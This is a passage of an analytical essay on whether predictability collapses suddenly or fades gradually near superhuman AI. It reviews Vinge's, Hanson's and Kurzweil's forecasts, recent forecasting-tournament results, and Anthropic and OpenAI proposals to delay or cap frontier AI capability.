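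| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. They also depend on the waits continuing throughout the period of fastest progress, and on the longer wait starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement.

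Two or three days is too short a delay to halve any risk in the way the delay calculation assumes. If the six weeks do much good, it will be because Anthropic moved people to safety and security work. Anthropic could have done some of that without delaying the model, so a measure's value depends on more than how many days it postpones dangerous AI.

Lifland and colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, they would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI safe.

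The mathematician Olle Häggström compared developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's September proposal amounted to slowing to 50 km/h when only stopping was safe. After the November essay, he changed the 50 km/h to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Slowing down on the way to a cliff lets a driver stop in time only if they can see far enough ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car on a good dry road needs about 45 meters to stop from 90 km/h, 40 meters from 85, and 14 from 50. A driver who can see 20 meters ahead can therefore stop before the edge from 50 km/h but not from 85, and one who can see only one meter ahead can't stop in time from either speed. Amodei expects developers to notice if AI becomes too dangerous to build safely, and promises to stop if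 they do. He is assuming that they can see far enough ahead to stop in time, while Häggström assumes that they can hardly see at all.

Outsiders have trouble judging who is right. METR, an independent research group, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with AI's help. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors.

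### Limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it was vastly beyond our understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. They also complain that OpenAI must make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and that uncertainty can make a company race when it would prefer not to.

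Altman and Brockman start from the mild form of Vinge's claim, that people will understand superhuman minds less well than they understand past advances. Vinge expected everyone to cross into that world anyway, but Altman and Brockman want to stay where people can still follow what AI is doing. To do that, they need to know roughly where people will stop being able to follow it, and they need to know this before an AI reaches that point.

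They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of n words and gives probability p₁ to the word that actually comes first, p₂ to the second, and so on. Then

perplexity = 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If there are two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better. (Real models predict tokens, which can be parts of words.)

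On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. He expected that AI might help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

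According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. For example, two models could predict text equally well, but one might solve much harder problems because its developers had trained it to work on them for hours.

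A limit on perplexity amounts to a forecast that models whose perplexity stays above the limit won't be able to do certain dangerous things. Researchers could test this forecast on existing models by checking, for instance, how closely perplexity correlates with hacking skill. The test would be less informative about future models if developers used training methods that improved capabilities without lowering perplexity.

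The two companies' proposals also differ over who should decide. Amodei wants laws that let government agencies block a dangerous model. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on common standards, and they leave the role of government open. In the earlier example, a voluntary agreement can work if racing alone is worth 8, provided each company can see what the others are doing. If racing alone is worth 12, a law matters because it can bind a company that doesn't want to hold back.

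## Does predictability fall suddenly or gradually? Evidence from past forecasts

Amodei and Häggström disagree about how far ahead AI developers can see, but both would accept that forecasts get worse the further ahead people try to predict. Vinge's claim is more specific, and Hanson spelled out the difference in July 1998, in reply to Eugene Leitl. Forecasting from time A to a later time B gets harder as the gap grows, whatever the two dates are. Leitl seemed to claim that there is also a special time S, and that forecasting across S is harder than the length of the gap explains.

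Leitl wrote that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes". Hanson asked why it should, and pointed out the vast range of predictability between a wind-up toy, whose every move we can predict, and a being about which we can predict nothing.

### A wall or a fog

Vinge had described an opaque wall across the future. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, thought our ability to predict fades "into a fog of possibilities", as it usually does, and that people should try to foresee as much as they can. He thought there would be something like a wall only if the world started building minds that people can't now imagine before it had built many of the ones they can, and if the unimaginable minds were the important ones. He doubted this for the same reasons he rejected the comparison with goldfish.

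Forecasting errors would follow a different pattern if predictability fell suddenly than if it fell gradually. In a gradual decline, how far ahead we can predict depends on the question. Hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's share prices, but demographers can roughly predict the number of eighty-year-olds in 2060. If predictability fell suddenly in 2045, demographers would lose the last 15 years of their foresight, but share traders would lose nothing because they can't predict that far ahead anyway.

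Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, argued that an unpredictable future is nothing new. If a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, he wrote, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. A reader replied that people know a good deal about both, since shares tend to rise over the long run and climate scientists' estimates of warming differ by only a few degrees. Szabo's examples show that prediction can fail even when no superhuman intelligence exists, but questions that are easy today could still become hard once it arrives.

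In the 1998 discussion, Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even if a superintelligence appeared overnight, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines, so its effects would spread gradually. He thought a few superintelligences would make little difference, and millions would bring fast but continuous improvement. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize how they worked. More's argument is weaker if AI comes to run the institutions he expected to slow it down.

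### How a fog can look like a wall

Foresight that covers 20 years at the normal pace of change covers only two when change is ten times faster, so a gradual loss of predictability can look sudden. Suppose the pace jumps tenfold at the start of 2040 and stays there. Someone with 20 years of foresight at the start of 2030 uses half of it to reach 2040. The other half covers only one more year, so they can forecast only as far as the start of 2041.

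| Forecast made in | Normal years before the speed-up | Furthest date the forecaster can see |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 2030 |
| 2020 | 20 | 2040 |
| 2025 | 15 | Mid-2040 |
| 2030 | 10 | 2041 |
| 2035 | 5 | Mid-2041 |
| 2040 | 0 | 2042 |
| 2050 | Already past | 2052 |

Between 2010 and 2020, the furthest date the forecaster can see moves forward by ten years. Over the next 20 years, it moves by only two. After 2040, it moves forward one year every year again, always staying two years ahead of the forecaster. The slowdown before 2040 can look like a fixed limit on prediction just after that year, although this example has no such limit.

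To tell whether forecasts get worse only because change is faster, researchers would have to measure how far ahead a forecast looks in amounts of change instead of years. Suppose that in 2041, ten normal years' worth of change takes one year. If forecasts across that much change are as accurate as they were in 2010, only the pace has changed. If they are much less accurate, something other than speed has made forecasting harder, perhaps minds that nobody had imagined. But there is no agreed unit of change, and different parts of society speed up by different amounts. If More is right that institutions are slow, and laws change only twice as fast while software changes ten times as fast, a forecaster who could once see twenty years ahead about both can now see ten years ahead about laws and two about software.

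Predictability ends at a fixed point, rather than fading gradually, only if change becomes infinitely fast. In the version of Sandberg's equation where knowledge becomes infinite at year 50, someone who can forecast across one doubling of knowledge can see from year 0 to year 25, and from year 40 to year 45. Each forecast covers half the remaining time, so none reaches year 50. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who took part in the 1998 discussion, objected that a "simple resistive term" can remove any such singularity, and that real processes always have such a term.

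### Vinge's own forecasts

Nobody can yet check Vinge's claims about the world after the singularity, but some of his forecasts about the years leading up to it are old enough to score. Forecasts of when AI will arrive should be scored separately from forecasts of its effects on society, since people can be good at one and bad at the other.

Vinge believed in 1993 that someone would create greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and he gave a window of 2005 to 2030 for its arrival. The 30 years ended in 2023 without a machine that beats people at everything, but the window has four years left. He based both forecasts on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and that method has worked fairly well. If superhuman AI arrives in 2035, he will have missed by five years in a forecast that extended 37 years ahead.

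He was less accurate about how superhuman intelligence would be reached. He thought amplifying human intelligence, for instance by linking people more closely to computers, was very likely a much easier way to get there than building AI. People with computers can do far more than they could in 1993, but it is AI models that have begun to solve problems that had defeated the best mathematicians.

Vinge expected automation to replace "higher- and higher-level jobs". This has largely come true, but not in the order the phrase suggests. AI began to take over the work of programmers and mathematicians while people were still driving most trucks. He also expected productive work to be confined to an ever smaller elite, and lasting technological unemployment to finally arrive. That hasn't happened, at least in the national figures. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) puts American unemployment in 2025 at 4%,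 with 62.6% of adults in the labor force. The fall in employment among young people in exposed occupations could be the beginning of what Vinge described, but productive work is still far from confined to a small elite.

Vinge's most unusual forecast was the sign he proposed in 1998, that engineers would turn to non-deterministic methods more like those of biology. If they did, he thought the most powerful systems of 2008 to 2013 might be best described in animal terms. If they kept to deterministic methods, he would bet that software would hit a ceiling, with each tenfold improvement in hardware adding only a fixed amount of ability.

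Developers build today's leading AI models by training networks of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, on enormous amounts of data rather than by writing rules line by line. The same request can produce different answers. This is close to what Vinge described, though it became the usual way to build the most capable AI several years later than he suggested. It is also only loosely biological, since the training relies on calculus rather than anything like natural selection.

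Specialists with much more recent information made worse guesses about the details. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that most people in 2017 were betting on agents that learned from scratch by doing harder and harder tasks, such as computer games. Training on huge datasets worked better. Vinge's forecast survived partly because it was vague enough to cover both methods. Nobody can yet score the second half of his forecast, that these methods would lead to the singularity.

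### Kurzweil and the next curve to bend

Kurzweil's record shows how far the two kinds of forecast can diverge. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares an essay he wrote in 2001 with what happened next. Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would allow the American economy to grow faster than 3.5% a year, the rate policymakers then treated as the safe limit. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, when the housing bubble was starting, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began about seven years later was the deepest since the Great Depression.

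In 2024, Kurzweil explained that official figures leave out most of the value of free digital products. Americans who used social media in 2020 spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook. Valued at the minimum wage, that time was worth $287 billion a year, and by a similar method all social media was worth over $1 trillion.

The explanation has some merit, but it accounts for only a small part of the forecast's error. A trillion dollars was about 5% of American output in 2020, whereas output that year would have been about a third larger if the economy had grown by 3.5% a year since 2001. FAI also notes that governments can't tax benefits that never appear in anyone's income, so such growth would not pay for pensions even if Kurzweil is right.

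Kurzweil maintains that AGI is roughly on the schedule he proposed in 2005, and he may turn out to be right. If so, he will have predicted its arrival decades ahead, even though he misjudged ordinary economic growth from the first year.

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, thought forecasters trust the wrong curves because people pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak", which is the most exciting trend of the moment. People first extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Growth in population and energy use slowed, and people turned to computers before expansion into space had time to slow too. Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

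In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to past population figures that gave an infinite population for 13 November 2026. A little over eight billion people were alive on that day.

Vinge replied to Chislenko that computing deserved special attention because it could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, whereas a larger population or more energy would not. So far Vinge has been closer to right, since computing power kept growing for decades after Chislenko expected people to lose interest in it. But Chislenko's warning applies to each new measure that forecasters adopt, including the length of the tasks that AI can do.

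### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasters have recently tended to expect too little of AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). It asked them 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

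| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in mathematics by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Mathematical Olympiad question, an uninformed guess of 50% would have done better than either group. For that question, three years was beyond the forecasters' prediction horizon. But the four questions are not independent, because an advance that raises one score tends to raise the others, so the forecasters may have made one mistake rather than four.

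The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. It would not have surprised More that machines' problem-solving improved faster than people's ability to build machines in large numbers.

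Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the present trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. Events were therefore already fairly hard to predict two or three years ahead, before anyone had built a superintelligence.

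The institute also regularly surveys experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first survey, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. That summer, the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten.

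Alexander gives two possible explanations for the repeated underestimates. Forecasters may have been unlucky once, in a way that affected every question about AI. Or their usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past may work badly for AI, where a big idea such as scaling laws (which describe how models improve as developers use more data and computing) has worked better. Neither explanation requires an opaque wall beyond which prediction fails. Forecasters can correct for errors that go in the same direction every year, but errors about what lies behind such a wall would have no consistent direction.

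Some forecasts were too bold. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere, and Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, called the prediction "clearly wrong". It was more accurate about what the technology could do than about how quickly other companies would use it.

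The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a result that looks very much like a compressed horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time managed tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. Within three weeks of the survey's start, AI had made about five-sixths of the progress that the median expert expected over eight months. The experts may have been right about the next step and wrong only about how long it would take. But one model's score is thin evidence, and AI may have gone well past 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

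The same survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as a person and does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

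Others expect it much sooner. In an essay published on 13 November 2026, Patel predicted AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Buntz writes in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that Patel thinks AI matching the best AI researchers is a couple of years away, or possibly only months. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

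Patel and Erdil disagree partly because of wording, since full automation requires more than matching experts. But even if they had used the same definitions, their disagreement would be about when S happens, and they could still agree completely about how hard it is to predict the world after S.

### Forecasts of society with much better AI

Economists have also forecast what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave this "rapid" scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecasts for the United States in that scenario were as follows.

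| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth in productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |

AI specialists expected faster growth, of 3.7% in 2030 and 5.3% in 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Even this is far below the growth needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Economists who expected growth of 3.5% thought the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger than in their unconditional forecast.

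The economists were most uncertain about the rapid scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger reports, but they still gave central estimates for it. People would answer this way if they believed that predictability falls gradually. If they believed it falls suddenly, they would give very wide ranges or refuse to answer. But the survey shows only what the economists believe about their own foresight, and people can be confident and wrong, as Kurzweil was in 2001.

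Experts' view of AI's overall importance has changed more slowly than AI itself. The panel uses a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. On average, experts in spring 2026 gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average level forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

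The panel's next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about cybercrime, the erosion of democracy, and catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Experts put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2022 tournament doesn't help us decide whether to trust these numbers, because participants who did well on its short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly.

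### Questions that would separate a wall from a fog

No forecast made before superhuman AI has been scored after its arrival, so we can't rule out from past forecasts that predictability will fall suddenly at that point. The record mostly shows how well people forecast before that point. Even then, they predicted economic growth badly, underestimated AI's abilities and were too optimistic about green technology.

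AI has already crossed some smaller thresholds that once looked decisive. In *Grant Sanderson* (July 2026), Patel recalled asking Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson had answered that it would be one more benchmark, with no sudden revelation, and Patel now thought he was right. AI won gold in 2025 and ordinary life went on. This is only weak evidence against the idea that crossing a threshold makes everything unpredictable at once, because a system that excels at one kind of problem is a poor stand-in for one that is superhuman at everything.

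Calibration scores would not reveal a sudden loss of predictability either. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead, which found that four forecasting platforms were well calibrated overall but biased in some highly consequential areas. But someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated without being able to predict any of the tosses. A forecaster who could predict nothing after a sudden loss of predictability, and knew it, might be equally well calibrated.

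A better measure is whether forecasters give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. By this measure, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead do as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Both groups were answering the same kinds of questions, so how far ahead people can predict depends at least partly on the forecaster.

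AI might extend the horizon further. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans, rather than level off near them because the world can't be predicted any better. If an AI could forecast across 60 years' worth of normal change instead of 20, it could still forecast six years ahead when change was ten times faster.

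The first useful results may come in 2030. If the rapid scenario has happened by then, the institute can compare actual growth and employment with what economists said would follow. The forecasts could be wrong by a percentage point or two, which is common in economics, or by so much that random guesses would have done as well. If the scenario hasn't happened, the conditional forecasts can't be scored. It may also be hard to decide whether it has happened. Aigazine reports that the panel's experts gave it a 23% chance, but the experts were asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The 2022 tournament also has a question about whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1%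 chance, and experts 9%.

Forecasters could design a sharper test by asking many kinds of question about the same two dates, one a year before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists and the other a year after. The questions might cover population, election results, the price of electricity, the largest companies and the leading AI models. If accuracy fell to that of a random guess on all of them at once, including population, that would be strong evidence that predictability falls suddenly. If predictability falls gradually, forecasts about AI models would fail first and those about population last. Forecasters would also need to ask the same questions about two ordinary dates two years apart, to measure how much accuracy normally falls over that time.

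Even this test would miss the worst cases, because people can score a forecast about population or electricity prices only if they survive and still collect statistics. The results would therefore come only from milder transitions, which are probably easier to predict.

Researchers can try something similar before superhuman AI exists. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about the rise of civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, which lets them check conditional forecasts that nobody could check in the real world. They could also introduce a far stronger player halfway through a game and see whether forecasts about the later turns suddenly get worse.

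Alexander mentions a more ambitious experiment, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. If they trained one only on texts written before 1760, they could ask it to forecast the century in which Britain industrialized, and compare its accuracy with that of a similar AI forecasting a quieter century. The industrial revolution is one of the benchmarks for transformative AI, so a sudden drop in accuracy would be the closest thing yet to evidence for a wall. A gradual decline would favor Hanson, though he would still have to argue that superhuman minds are no harder to predict than steam engines and their owners.
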